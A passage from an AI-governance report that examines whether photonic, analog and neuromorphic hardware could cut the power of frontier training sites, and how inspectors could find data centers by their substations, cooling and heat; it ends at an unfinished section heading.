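Another approach avoids the backward pass. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) describes a method that changes all the chip's settings slightly at random, checks whether the loss went up or down, and adjusts the settings accordingly. Each step takes 16 forward passes, however many settings there are. A network with 1,796 settings, which had first been trained digitally in the ordinary way, read handwritten digits with 94.49 percent accuracy. The chip was simulated and had not yet been built. A larger network would probably need many more steps, because each measurement yields only one number about all the settings together, though the paper predicts that the method will scale well because the number of forward passes per step stays the same.

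### The billion-parameter optical experiment

Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 1.07 billion parameters in an optical experiment far larger than the others. Their paper, *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, calls this by far a record for unconventional hardware.

Direct feedback alignment replaces part of the backward pass. It sends the final error straight to every block of layers through a fixed random matrix, instead of passing it back through the weights of each block in turn. This works because the forward weights gradually adjust during training so that the random feedback becomes useful. An optical device can supply the random matrix. A laser beam carries the error into a material that scatters it, and a camera records the result. At full size, the device does the equivalent of 1,500 trillion operations per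 second on less than 30 watts.

But the matrix never changes, so the optical device holds none of the model's weights. Electronic chips ran the forward pass and did ordinary backpropagation inside each block. Only 330 million of the parameters received the optical signal directly. To reduce the number of optical operations, the team limited the model's context to 24 tokens and trained it on about 1.2 million tokens. Training took about 20 hours, compared with 2 hours for ordinary backpropagation in the same configuration, and the optically trained model learned somewhat more slowly.

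Optical training did better on a climate task with very wide inputs, where a 134-million-parameter model was nearly as accurate as one trained the ordinary way. Wang and colleagues also timed simple networks of increasing size. In the largest, with 96 layers of 3,080 units, the optical method took 13.09 milliseconds per sample and backpropagation took 13.39. They hope for a bigger advantage in frontier models, whose layers are wider.

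### Neuromorphic chips

Spiking networks have trouble with the slope as well. A unit either sends a pulse or does not, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, and the slope is zero almost everywhere. Researchers can train these networks on a GPU by substituting a smooth slope for the real one. On the chip, they often use local rules, which change a connection according to the timing of pulses on either side of it. These rules suit the hardware because they don't need a backward pass or its stored activations. But they provide little information about how a connection deep inside a large network contributed to the final error.

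Experiments in training spiking chips are tiny. *GHz spiking neuromorphic photonic chip with in-situ training* (2025) first tested its method with four input and four output neurons, which learned to distinguish images of the letters S, J, T and U. Peddie argues that language models are a poor match for spiking chips even for inference, because a transformer does dense arithmetic across all its weights and leaves few units idle. He writes that no neuromorphic chip runs Llama- or GPT-class models efficiently.

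### How far this is from a frontier run

Training compute gives a rough common scale. The estimates below use six operations per parameter for each training example or token. For Wu and colleagues, they also assume 20 tokens per parameter.

| Experiment | What the new hardware did | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashtiani and colleagues | Both passes, on a real photonic chip | 24 | $3 \times 10^{5}$ |
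| Wang and colleagues | Random feedback only, on a real optical device | 1.07 billion | $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Wu and colleagues | Forward and backward multiplications, in simulation | 123.6 million | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ |
| EU threshold, for comparison | | | $10^{25}$ |

Even the simulated run is more than five million times smaller than the EU's threshold. Size alone doesn't prove the methods will fail, since GPU training also began with small networks. But electronics did nearly all the work in the experiment with the most parameters, and the experiment in which the chip did nearly everything had only 24 weights.

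A convincing result would combine what these experiments did separately. A team would train an ordinary transformer from scratch on physical devices, with at least a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. That is about $10^{20}$ operations, still far below any legal threshold. The model would reach the same loss as a digital one trained on the same text, and any gap in loss would not grow across several model sizes. Training would use much less energy than on current GPUs, even counting converters, lasers, digital buffers and the host computer. Many devices would also have to work together on one model, because frontier training takes thousands of chips. If a team reported all of this, regulators should stop assuming that training needs GPU-like chips. A new record for operations per watt, or a larger model with digitally trained weights, would not be enough.

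### Why "inference only" is a weaker limit than it sounds

A chip that cannot update weights can still do much of the computation involved in training a modern model. After learning from text, models practice on problems through reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at each problem, which is inference and can therefore run on such a chip. A grader then scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make successful ones more likely.

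How much of the compute this takes depends on how many of the attempts the developer learns from. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on a fraction $f$ of the generated tokens, the share of operations that goes into generation is

$$\frac{2}{2 + 6f}.$$

This share is 25 percent if the developer uses every token, 57 percent if it uses a quarter of them, and 77 percent if it uses a tenth. Developers have reason to discard tokens from problems where all attempts succeed or all fail, because comparing those attempts teaches the model nothing.

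Generation can take an even larger share of the time. The model generates an answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights for each new token, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. If a GPU performs a tenth as many operations per second when generating as when training, generation takes 77 percent of the time even if the developer trains on every token. Serving many requests together narrows this difference in speed, and longer answers tend to widen it. NorthPole and other in-memory chips are well suited to generation because they read weights quickly.

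Each update changes the model, so the inference chips then need the new weights. Chips with ordinary digital memory can reload them easily, but an analog array has to rewrite its cells, which takes time and wears them out. A developer could reload the weights less often, but the attempts would then come from an older version of the model. Analog noise also makes the model generating the attempts slightly different from the one the GPUs are training, which can make learning less stable. The same noise would make it harder for an inspector to rerun a workload and compare the results.

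Cheap inference also makes a finished model more capable. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts and the user can recognize a correct answer. With 10 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or 18 percent. With 100 attempts, it is 87 percent. If new hardware made inference ten times cheaper, a user could go from 18 to 87 percent on the same budget, without further training. Repeated attempts help most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics or programming, and do little for problems the model never solves.

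The photonic industry is aiming at inference. Kalinin and colleagues cite an estimate that inference accounts for 90 percent of the energy AI uses in commercial deployments. Peddie expects photonic chips to work as inference coprocessors beside GPUs, and does not expect photonic or neuromorphic chips to displace Nvidia before 2028.

### What this means for the three cases

The inference-only case fits the evidence best. A developer would still need GPU-like chips for the first, long stage of training and for every later update, so rules on those chips would still reach it. But regulators would learn less from those chips about what the developer was doing. If reinforcement learning trained on a tenth of the generated tokens and all generation moved to new hardware, GPU-like chips would perform only 23 percent of the operations in that stage, and a regulator who looked only at GPU use would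 underestimate its size by more than three quarters. Regulators would also need to count inference chips, because whoever owns many of them could get more out of an existing model.

The tenfold case would require going beyond the design of Wu and colleagues. As long as ordinary digital chips compute the gradient, analog arrays can cut the energy for arithmetic by at most a factor of three. A factor of ten would require either computing gradients accurately in the new hardware or making the digital circuits that compute them much more efficient. Nobody has shown accurate gradient computation in the new hardware on a physical device at a useful scale.

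The hundredfold case is harder still, because gradients, converters, activation memory and everything else at the site would together have to use less than a hundredth of the power that GPU training needs now. None of the training experiments supports that, but they lend some support to the other half of the case, that new hardware might not need leading-edge fabs. Ashtiani and colleagues had their chip made in a standard silicon photonics process, and Microsoft's machine uses consumer-grade components.

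## How far efficiency gains would shrink a frontier data center

A chip that multiplies matrices on a hundredth of the energy does not make a data center a hundred times smaller, because the site also has to power memory, network switches, cooling and the ordinary processors that feed the chips. Suppose a share $f$ of the site's power goes to the operation that new hardware improves, and the hardware cuts the energy for that operation by a factor of $g$. For the same training run over the same number of days, the site's power falls to

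$$(1-f) + \frac{f}{g}$$

of its old level. With $f = 0.5$ and $g = 10$, the site needs 55 percent of the power it used before. Another tenfold gain, to $g = 100$, only brings it down to 50.5 percent, since after the first gain the improved operation accounts for just an eleventh of the remaining power.

The tenfold case therefore requires $f$ to be at least 0.9, and the hundredfold case at least 0.99. Even those values are enough only if the improved operation uses no power. Cutting the site's power to a tenth requires a $g$ of 19 when $f = 0.95$, and cutting it to a hundredth requires a $g$ of 199 when $f = 0.995$.

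### Where the power goes

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in December 2025 that GPUs use about 41 percent of a frontier AI data center's power at full load. Other server components, including CPUs and the links between GPUs, use 22 percent. Switches and other equipment outside the servers use 9 percent, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses account for about 29 percent. Epoch based most of these figures on Nvidia's specifications, not on measurements at real sites.

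Other estimates of the GPUs' share of power are higher. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives 50 to 60 percent for very large data centers. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. Each can draw up to 1,200 watts, but Meta's planners calculated that the cluster would do the most work if they limited each GPU to 80 percent of that, or 960 watts, and installed more GPUs. At that limit, the GPUs would use about 80 megawatts, or 53 percent of the site's power.

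Cooling power shouldn't be treated as fixed, though. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a site whose chips use less power also needs less cooling. If cooling and losses shrink in proportion to the equipment's power, an analyst can calculate $f$ as a share of that power alone. GPUs then account for 57 percent of it, on Epoch's figures.

Not all of a GPU's power goes to arithmetic either. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the energy that a B200, a recent Nvidia GPU, uses for one large matrix multiplication. Moving data took 17.9 percent, and less than a quarter of that went to reading the separate memory chips. Arithmetic took at most the other 82 percent, which also includes the background power the chip draws whatever it is doing. Combining these figures with Epoch's gives a rough idea of what different improvements could achieve.

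| What the new hardware improves | Share of equipment power ($f$) | Site power left at $g = 10$ | Site power left at $g = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic inside the GPU | 47% at most | 58% | 53% |
| The whole GPU | 57% | 48% | 43% |
| The whole server | 88% | 21% | 13% |
| All equipment, including switches | 100% | 10% | 1% |

The first row applies to Microsoft's projection that a future optical computer could be more than 100 times as efficient as leading GPUs. If only arithmetic became that efficient, a training site would still need about half its power. If analog arrays did only two of the three large multiplications in a training step, as in the design of Wu and colleagues, $f$ would be about 0.31 and the site would need at least 69 percent. Even if the servers used no power, the switches and other equipment would still need 12 percent, which is more than the 10 percent allowed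 in the tenfold case.

The table may understate how much a data center would shrink if its chips were faster as well as more efficient. If one new chip did the work of ten GPUs, a developer would need fewer servers, and so fewer fans and CPUs. But the new chip would also need to receive data ten times as fast. Meta gave each GPU twice the network bandwidth of Nvidia's reference design because it projected that large clusters would otherwise run more slowly. Ardestani and colleagues put the GB200's performance per watt at twice the H100's, and they attribute the gain to its faster network and larger groups of directly linked GPUs as well as its arithmetic. A tenfold gain for a whole site would probably need improvements in all of these.

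### Why memory matters more in inference

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) treats data movement as the main energy problem, which seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' figure of 17.9 percent. The difference comes from how often the chip reuses each number it fetches.

According to *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), one 16-bit operation in a matrix multiplication on Nvidia's A100 takes 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one byte from the separate memory chips takes about 105. A 16-bit weight is two bytes long, so fetching it takes as much energy as 300 operations. In training, each fetched weight is used for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the energy. When a chip generates text for a single user, each fetched weight is used for only two operations, and fetching takes more than 99 percent of the combined energy.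 Fetching and arithmetic use equal energy when the chip serves about 150 users at once.

During long conversations, a GPU can draw nearly full power while doing very little arithmetic. *AMMA* (2026) reports a test in which an H100 running the attention step of a language model, which draws on earlier text, used only 5 percent of its arithmetic capacity but drew 693 watts, close to its 700-watt limit. The memory chips used less than 200 watts, and background power was 125 watts. Most of the remaining 370 or so watts went to on-chip data links, a cache that helped little, and control circuits.

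A photonic multiplier would save almost nothing in that test because the test involves so little multiplication. An in-memory chip could save a great deal if it kept the data where the arithmetic happens. In-memory hardware therefore has a much larger $f$ in inference than in training, even without counting its difficulties with weight updates.

### Whether developers would keep the savings

All of this assumes that the training run stays the same. A developer with more efficient hardware could instead use the same power to train a larger model. Economists call this the rebound effect, where efficiency gains increase use and the extra use cancels part or all of the expected saving.

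The English economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme version in *The Coal Question* (1865). More efficient steam engines made goods and transport cheaper, and people bought so much more of them that Britain burned more coal than before. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his claim that, as a rule, "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption".

Efficiency gains can also make a single GPU faster without reducing its power draw. Under heavy load, a B200 reaches its power limit of about 1,000 watts and slows its clock to stay there. Liu and colleagues wrote a version of a matrix multiplication that used 5.6 percent less energy than the best one in Nvidia's library. This let the chip raise its clock speed and run the multiplication 5.19 percent faster, still at about 1,000 watts.

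How far demand rises depends on its price elasticity, $\varepsilon$. At an elasticity of 1.5, a price cut of 1 percent leads buyers to buy about 1.5 percent more. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is constant, that energy is the only cost of computing, and that sellers pass on the whole saving. If the whole site becomes $g$ times as efficient, the price of an operation falls by a factor of $g$, and buyers want $g^{\varepsilon}$ times as many operations. Each operation takes $1/g$ of the old energy, so total energy use changes by a factor of

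$$g^{\varepsilon} \times \frac{1}{g} = g^{\varepsilon - 1}.$$

A tenfold efficiency gain raises total energy use about 3.2-fold at $\varepsilon = 1.5$, leaves it unchanged at $\varepsilon = 1$, and cuts it to about a third at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

There seems to be no good estimate of $\varepsilon$ for AI training. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, study whether cryptocurrency mining would use less energy if miners did useful calculations. They needed an elasticity for matrix multiplication and knew of none. The closest figures they found were for rented cloud computers: 1.2 for Amazon's service in 2013, 0.63 to 0.94 in a more recent study, and about 0.5 in another. In this formula, a tenfold efficiency gain would raise energy use 1.6-fold if $\varepsilon$ were 1.2 and cut it to 43 percent of its original level if $\varepsilon$ were 0.63.

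In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report preliminary short-run elasticities just above one for purchases of language-model services, and see limited scope for a Jevons paradox. *Carbon Connect* (2024) cites earlier research in which the rebound canceled only 10 to 40 percent of the saving. By contrast, *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps, has no natural limit as long as more compute gives better answers.

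The market estimates come from existing customers responding to ordinary price changes, which are far smaller than a tenfold drop. Customers also need time to find new uses, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher than the short-run one. None of the estimates covers a developer's choice of how large a model to train.

### Saving energy or saving money

Energy is a small part of the cost of an AI data center. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), a 1-gigawatt data center on the ground may cost \$35 billion to \$60 billion to build and about \$1 billion a year to run. Spread over five years, construction comes to \$7 billion to \$12 billion a year. Even if electricity accounted for all the running costs, it would make up only 8 to 12.5 percent of the annual total.

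Let $s$ be that share. When only the energy gets cheaper, total energy use changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{g}\left[(1-s)+\frac{s}{g}\right]^{-\varepsilon}.$$

With $s = 0.125$, $g = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1.5$, energy use falls to 12 percent of its old level, whereas under the simpler formula it would triple. The true rebound would be somewhat larger, because a site that draws less power also needs less cooling and electrical equipment. Still, developers don't have much reason to buy more computing if new hardware saves only electricity.

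The size of the site therefore depends on what kind of improvement the new chip offers. If the chip costs the same as a GPU and draws the same power but works ten times as fast, a developer with a fixed budget buys as many chips as before and gets ten times the compute from a site that uses just as much power. If the chip instead matches the GPU's price and speed but draws a tenth of the power, the same budget buys no more compute than before, apart from what the developer saves on electricity and cooling, and the site shrinks to about a tenth of the size. Both chips perform ten times as many operations per watt as a GPU, so an analyst predicting the size of future sites also needs to know the new hardware's operations per dollar.

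A shortage of electricity could keep sites large even with the second kind of chip. Ardestani and colleagues write that power supply now limits AI development more than accelerator supply does. They plan for a fixed amount of power and try to fit as much computing into it as possible, since electricity costs little compared with the buildings and chips. A company that did the same would use the saved power to run more chips, as long as it could afford them. If each chip drew a tenth of the power, the company would need ten times as many to use the same amount, and it would probably run out of money first.

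### Growth in power since 2019

So far, developers have built systems that use more power despite gains in efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Among the leading ones, computing performance per watt rose 1.34-fold each year, while power needs doubled annually. Over six years, that amounts to a nearly sixfold gain in efficiency and a 64-fold rise in power. The system with the highest computing performance in early 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, drew 13 megawatts. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, drew about 300 megawatts. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but it includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

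If the trend continued, the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues doubt any single site could get that much power, and suggest that companies might spread training over several locations instead. Sites were still growing in 2026. Ardestani and colleagues describe Meta's 150 megawatts as one part of a planned 1-gigawatt cluster.

Total electricity use by the world's data centers has also grown, from about 270 terawatt-hours in 2020 to about 485 in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by Our World in Data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that the agency expects about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI-focused sites tripling their use. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major makers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts.

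Sites grew rapidly even as chips steadily became more efficient, but these figures don't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Pilz and colleagues attribute it mainly to a surge of investment as AI became commercially useful, and companies might have built even more power-hungry sites if their chips had not improved. During those years, GPUs improved mostly by doing more work per chip, and their power draw went up. New hardware that draws much less power at the same price could change this pattern.

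### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of efficiency gains on the gap between large and small developers. It defines compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training, including improvements in both hardware and algorithms.

The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper. Training a model to classify images in the standard ImageNet test with 93 percent accuracy cost more than \$1,000 in 2017 and only \$5 by 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending buys a better model. The largest spenders benefit too, so they usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

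Leading developers' advantage over smaller ones can shrink where better performance stops being useful. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has brought almost no benefit since. Smaller developers can also avoid the cost of training if a leader releases its model's weights or someone steals them.

Rebound works through the performance effect. If leading developers use each efficiency gain for larger training runs, their sites will keep using hundreds of megawatts, and regulators can keep finding the frontier by looking for large sites. But rebound does not reduce the access effect. Suppose some dangerous capability today takes a training run on a 300-megawatt site like Colossus. If whole sites become ten times as efficient, the same run will need 30 megawatts, however much power the leaders use for larger runs. If sites become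 a hundred times as efficient, it will need 3 megawatts, about what one of the 60 main switchboards at Meta's site can supply.

A developer willing to wait could use less power. A training run needs a certain number of operations, and a site with a third of the power can perform them in three times as many days. Inspectors might still notice a site of 10 or 3 megawatts, but they would have far more places to look.

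The size of the leader's advantage also determines how much warning governments get. A follower with a tenth of the leader's power can repeat the leader's training run once efficiency has risen tenfold. With gradual progress this takes years, giving governments time to prepare defenses. If new hardware made everyone's sites ten times as efficient overnight, that follower could start at once. But the leaders would probably get the new hardware first. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips and probably get them earlier and more cheaply than their customers, so a new kind of chip might widen the gap before narrowing it.

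### Comparison with ordinary progress

Efficiency would keep improving without new kinds of hardware. The table shows how long a tenfold or hundredfold gain takes at various constant rates. The rates for image classification come from two studies that Pilz, Heim and Brown cite. The rate for language models, a threefold gain each year, is an assumption.

| Kind of progress | Gain per year | Years to tenfold | Years to hundredfold |
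|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per watt, leading clusters | 1.34 | 7.9 | 15.7 |
| Performance per chip, leading clusters | 1.6 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Image-classification algorithms, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| Image-classification algorithms, 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Language-model algorithms, assumed | 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

A tenfold improvement in hardware would therefore equal about five years of progress in speed per chip and almost eight in energy efficiency, which determines the size of a site.

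Algorithms have improved faster than chips, but estimates of how fast vary widely. The two studies of image classification cover overlapping years, yet their estimates of how long a tenfold gain takes differ by almost a factor of two. Progress in language models is harder to measure because their abilities are so varied, and a twofold or fourfold gain each year would also be plausible.

Gains in hardware efficiency and algorithms multiply. If performance per watt rises 1.34-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the power needed for a fixed capability falls about fourfold each year, or tenfold every 20 months. At the table's lowest rate for algorithms, a tenfold fall takes nearly three years. On these assumptions, within two or three years a site would need only a tenth of the power for the same capability anyway. A tenfold gain from new hardware would bring that date forward, and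 would hurt mainly by leaving regulators less time.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem than more efficient chips for rules based on operation counts. More efficient chips don't change the number of operations in a training run, but an algorithm that produces the same model with a tenth of the operations would cut a run from $10^{25}$ to $10^{24}$, below the EU's threshold.

### Site size in the three cases

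In the inference-only case, training sites need as much power as before, and they might even grow. Ardestani and colleagues note that the same cluster can serve users or train models. A company that moved its users to cheaper hardware could therefore use the freed GPUs and power for training. Sites that only run finished models would shrink, perhaps a lot, because moving data takes so much of their energy.

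A tenfold gain would require much more than an efficient multiplier. On Epoch's figures, the developer would have to cut the power used by the switches as well as the servers. Even then, frontier sites would probably stay large if the new hardware also made each operation much cheaper, or if electricity was so scarce that developers used every megawatt they could get. A run that takes 300 megawatts today would need only 30 megawatts, and governments would have to expect that well-funded newcomers could repeat it.

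A hundredfold gain would require everything at the site, including the network, to become about a hundred times more efficient. To keep their sites as large as before, leading developers would then need to buy a hundred times as much computing. They could afford that only if the price of computing fell almost as far as its energy use. Chips from older fabs might be cheap enough, but low energy use doesn't guarantee a low price. If the chips cost too much, even frontier sites could shrink to a few megawatts.

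## Finding a data center by its power, heat and buildings

Inspectors can learn that a data center exists without going inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalogue of AI data centers lists cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation as features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories in satellite images. A site has all three because it uses a lot of power, whatever chips it runs. Other clues depend on GPUs using a lot of power in a small space, so new hardware could remove them even if the site's total power stayed the same.

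### The visible signs

A substation converts high-voltage power from the grid for the site. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot with transformers and steel frames, while in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates it may be indoors. Its size gives a rough idea of how much power the site can draw. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies this method to xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. Another substation in the images was about the same size, which suggested a further 150 megawatts and matched the utility's plans. But a substation next to a data center may also serve unrelated customers.

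Backup generators look like long boxes in rows beside the main building. They burn diesel, so American sites normally need air-quality permits for them, and the permit documents list their number and capacity. At the largest AI sites, though, backup capacity is often far below peak demand. Some sites also use gas turbines as a main source of power. In spring 2025, photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 turbines at Colossus, which had permits for 15.

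Cooling equipment is the most useful sign for estimating power, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and estimates the capacity of each from features such as the number and size of its fans. If $n$ units can each remove $c$ megawatts of heat, the computers can use about

$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n\,c}{k},$$

where $k$ allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the result by 1.2 to 1.4, depending on the operator, gives the peak power of the whole site. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. It expects its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Mistaking the type of cooling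 can cause larger errors. All of this measures capacity, and the sites in the catalogue typically use 60 to 80 percent of theirs on average.

Heat should also show up in infrared images. Ansari lists infrared imaging as a way to find undeclared data centers, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a known site is running. The Federation of American Scientists suggests further research on how working data centers look in infrared satellite images. It expects useful detail from HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026 that takes infrared images at resolutions as fine as 3.5 meters per pixel.

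A data center is easier to spot during construction than once it is running. Builders clear land, lay foundations and put up steel over a year or more, and free satellite images with 10-meter pixels are enough to follow the main stages. After a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers found them by searching satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognizing buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. At a running data center, parked cars may be the only visible activity. Regular truck traffic suggests a warehouse, and a large building with only loading areas around it is probably one.

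A large site is also hard to keep secret because many people work on it, and any of them could reveal it. About 3,000 people from several organizations were on site at OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

### Signs that depend on GPUs

Two sites in Epoch AI's catalogue show that its method works for data centers that don't use GPUs. *Google Omaha* covers a site that runs Google's tensor processing units, and *Huawei Horinger* covers one in Inner Mongolia that runs Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI used cooling equipment and other evidence to estimate computer power at 237 megawatts for Omaha and 170 for Horinger.

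How much computing capacity those megawatts provide depends on the chip. Omaha has an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, or one for every 1.2 kilowatts. Horinger has 81,000, or one for every 2.1 kilowatts. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from what the owner has bought. An inspector who assumed a site had GPUs when it had chips ten times as efficient would underestimate its computing capacity tenfold.

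New hardware could also change what the site looks like. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a typical rack in a data center that doesn't do AI. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, according to Epoch AI, so operators use liquid cooling and put large equipment outdoors to get rid of the heat. But Amazon's standard buildings can already hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as racks use more power, but chips that used a tenth of the power in the same space would make it practical again.

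The size of the building also affects how easy a data center is to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a 10-megawatt GPU site that fits into about 2,000 square meters and has an array of cooling towers. That combination is unusual, since only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. If each rack used a tenth of the power, 10 megawatts of equipment would fill about 20,000 square meters, and a cooling tower on a building that size would not be unusual. The heat would also be spread over ten times the area, which would probably make the building harder to pick out in infrared.

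A photonic site might well fill a large building even if it used little power, because photonic chips hold few weights for their size. Inspectors would then have to look for a building that looks more like an ordinary data center than like today's AI sites.

### How small a site can get

Koopmanschap and Barten compare GPU sites of three sizes, allowing about one kilowatt for each H100.

A 10-megawatt site, enough for 10,000 H100s, has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, and researchers judge that satellites can find it reliably. A typical 1-megawatt site is not distinctive in its cooling or power use, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have similar air-cooled chillers and many of them also use power around the clock. A 100-kilowatt site fits into a 12-meter container and needs the kind of air conditioning found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

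Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts rests on one study, in which Joshua Clymer used a program to classify satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that one study cannot establish the smallest site anyone could detect, and intelligence agencies may do better.

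The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic about searching with ordinary satellite images. It considers them best suited to finding sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and doubts that analysts could reliably find even those without knowing roughly where to look. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Clymer's success rate, which measures only the ability to recognize a data center in a picture of the right building, a much easier task than finding that building in a whole country.

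Epoch AI's catalogue shows roughly how much a search of public sources can find. Koopmanschap and Barten used an early version, which had located sites containing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. By November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalogue covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Sites may be missing because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest ones and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, rather than because their owners hid them. But Epoch AI also says that it may have missed many data centers below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing capacity.

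### False alarms

Smaller data centers are harder to recognize, and more places resemble them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The count above 10 megawatts is probably too low, since it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. Other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, also use a lot of power day and night. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States alone, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts.

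Suppose one hidden AI site exists among $N$ ordinary ones, and a test catches it with probability $d$ but wrongly flags a share $p$ of the others. The chance that any given alarm is real is about

$$\frac{d}{d + pN}.$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $p = 0.01$, a search through 1,000 ordinary sites produces 10 false alarms, and about 8 percent of alarms are real. Inspectors could visit every flagged site. With 10,000 ordinary sites, there are 100 false alarms, and less than 1 percent of alarms are real. At 100 kilowatts, a search would have to include mid-sized businesses, of which the United States has millions, and each million would produce 10,000 false alarms. These figures are optimistic, because the test would probably also get less accurate as sites became less distinctive.

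The error rates here are invented because nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Ansari found no published study of how often other work is mistaken for AI training, and he argues that regulators need those numbers before they base decisions on power monitoring. A steady load of many megawatts may mean a site contains a large computer, but the computer could be simulating the climate or modeling financial markets. By his figures, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which a mid-sized business might use.

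### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten ask which part of an international AI agreement would fail first as dangerous models come to need less compute. They divide enforcement into three tasks: making sure monitored sites follow the rules, getting all new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are outside them. For each task, they look for the enforcement breaking point, the compute threshold at which a policy stops working.

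A lower threshold means more sites to monitor, which costs more, but inspectors can still watch each known site and cut its power as a last resort. Tracking new chips also works at any threshold, because governments can follow each chip from the factory whether it ends up in a cluster of 100 or 100,000. A secret chip factory could evade this tracking, but it would be larger and easier to find than the data center that used its chips.

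Inspectors don't know where to start looking for a hidden site, and every sign they could use gets weaker as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail first. They put its breaking point at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide the sites, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Their comparison probably makes chip tracking look better than it is. They judge detection by what researchers can do today, but for chip tracking they assume that governments have already set up a complete system, and they leave out legal and commercial obstacles. Tracking new chips also doesn't locate old ones. Public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unexplained. That million is a rough upper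 limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes, and worry that a government could spread one large training run over many sites of that size. They think searching might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. Their threshold is higher than Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000 because they assume a determined state is hiding the site.

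People may be a better source than satellites in that situation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the search for hidden data centers a separate part of verification. It relies mainly on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images as a less robust supplement. These human sources don't depend on the type of chip, although a smaller site has fewer employees who might talk.

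### What a 10-megawatt limit means for new hardware

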